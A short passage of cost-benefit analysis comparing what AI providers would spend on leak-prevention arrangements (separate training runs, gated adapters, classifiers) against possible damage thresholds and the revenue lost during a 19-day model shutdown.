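Suppose a safer arrangement lowers the probability of a leak by two percentage points. Two separate full runs, at an extra $497 million, would be worth it if a leak did more than about $25 billion of damage. Five full runs would be worth it if the damage exceeded $100 billion. Adapters on top of a gate, at an extra $22 million, would be worth it if the damage exceeded $1.1 billion.

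An attack that helped start an epidemic could exceed any of these thresholds, while a leak that let someone find routine software bugs would probably fall below all of them. Other people would bear most of the damage, so a provider that counted only its own losses would spend too little on prevention. Its own losses can still be large. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days after the government's order in June. If the provider in the example earned $400 million a year from its model, a shutdown of that length would cost it about $21 million in sales, slightly more than its yearly budget for classifiers.
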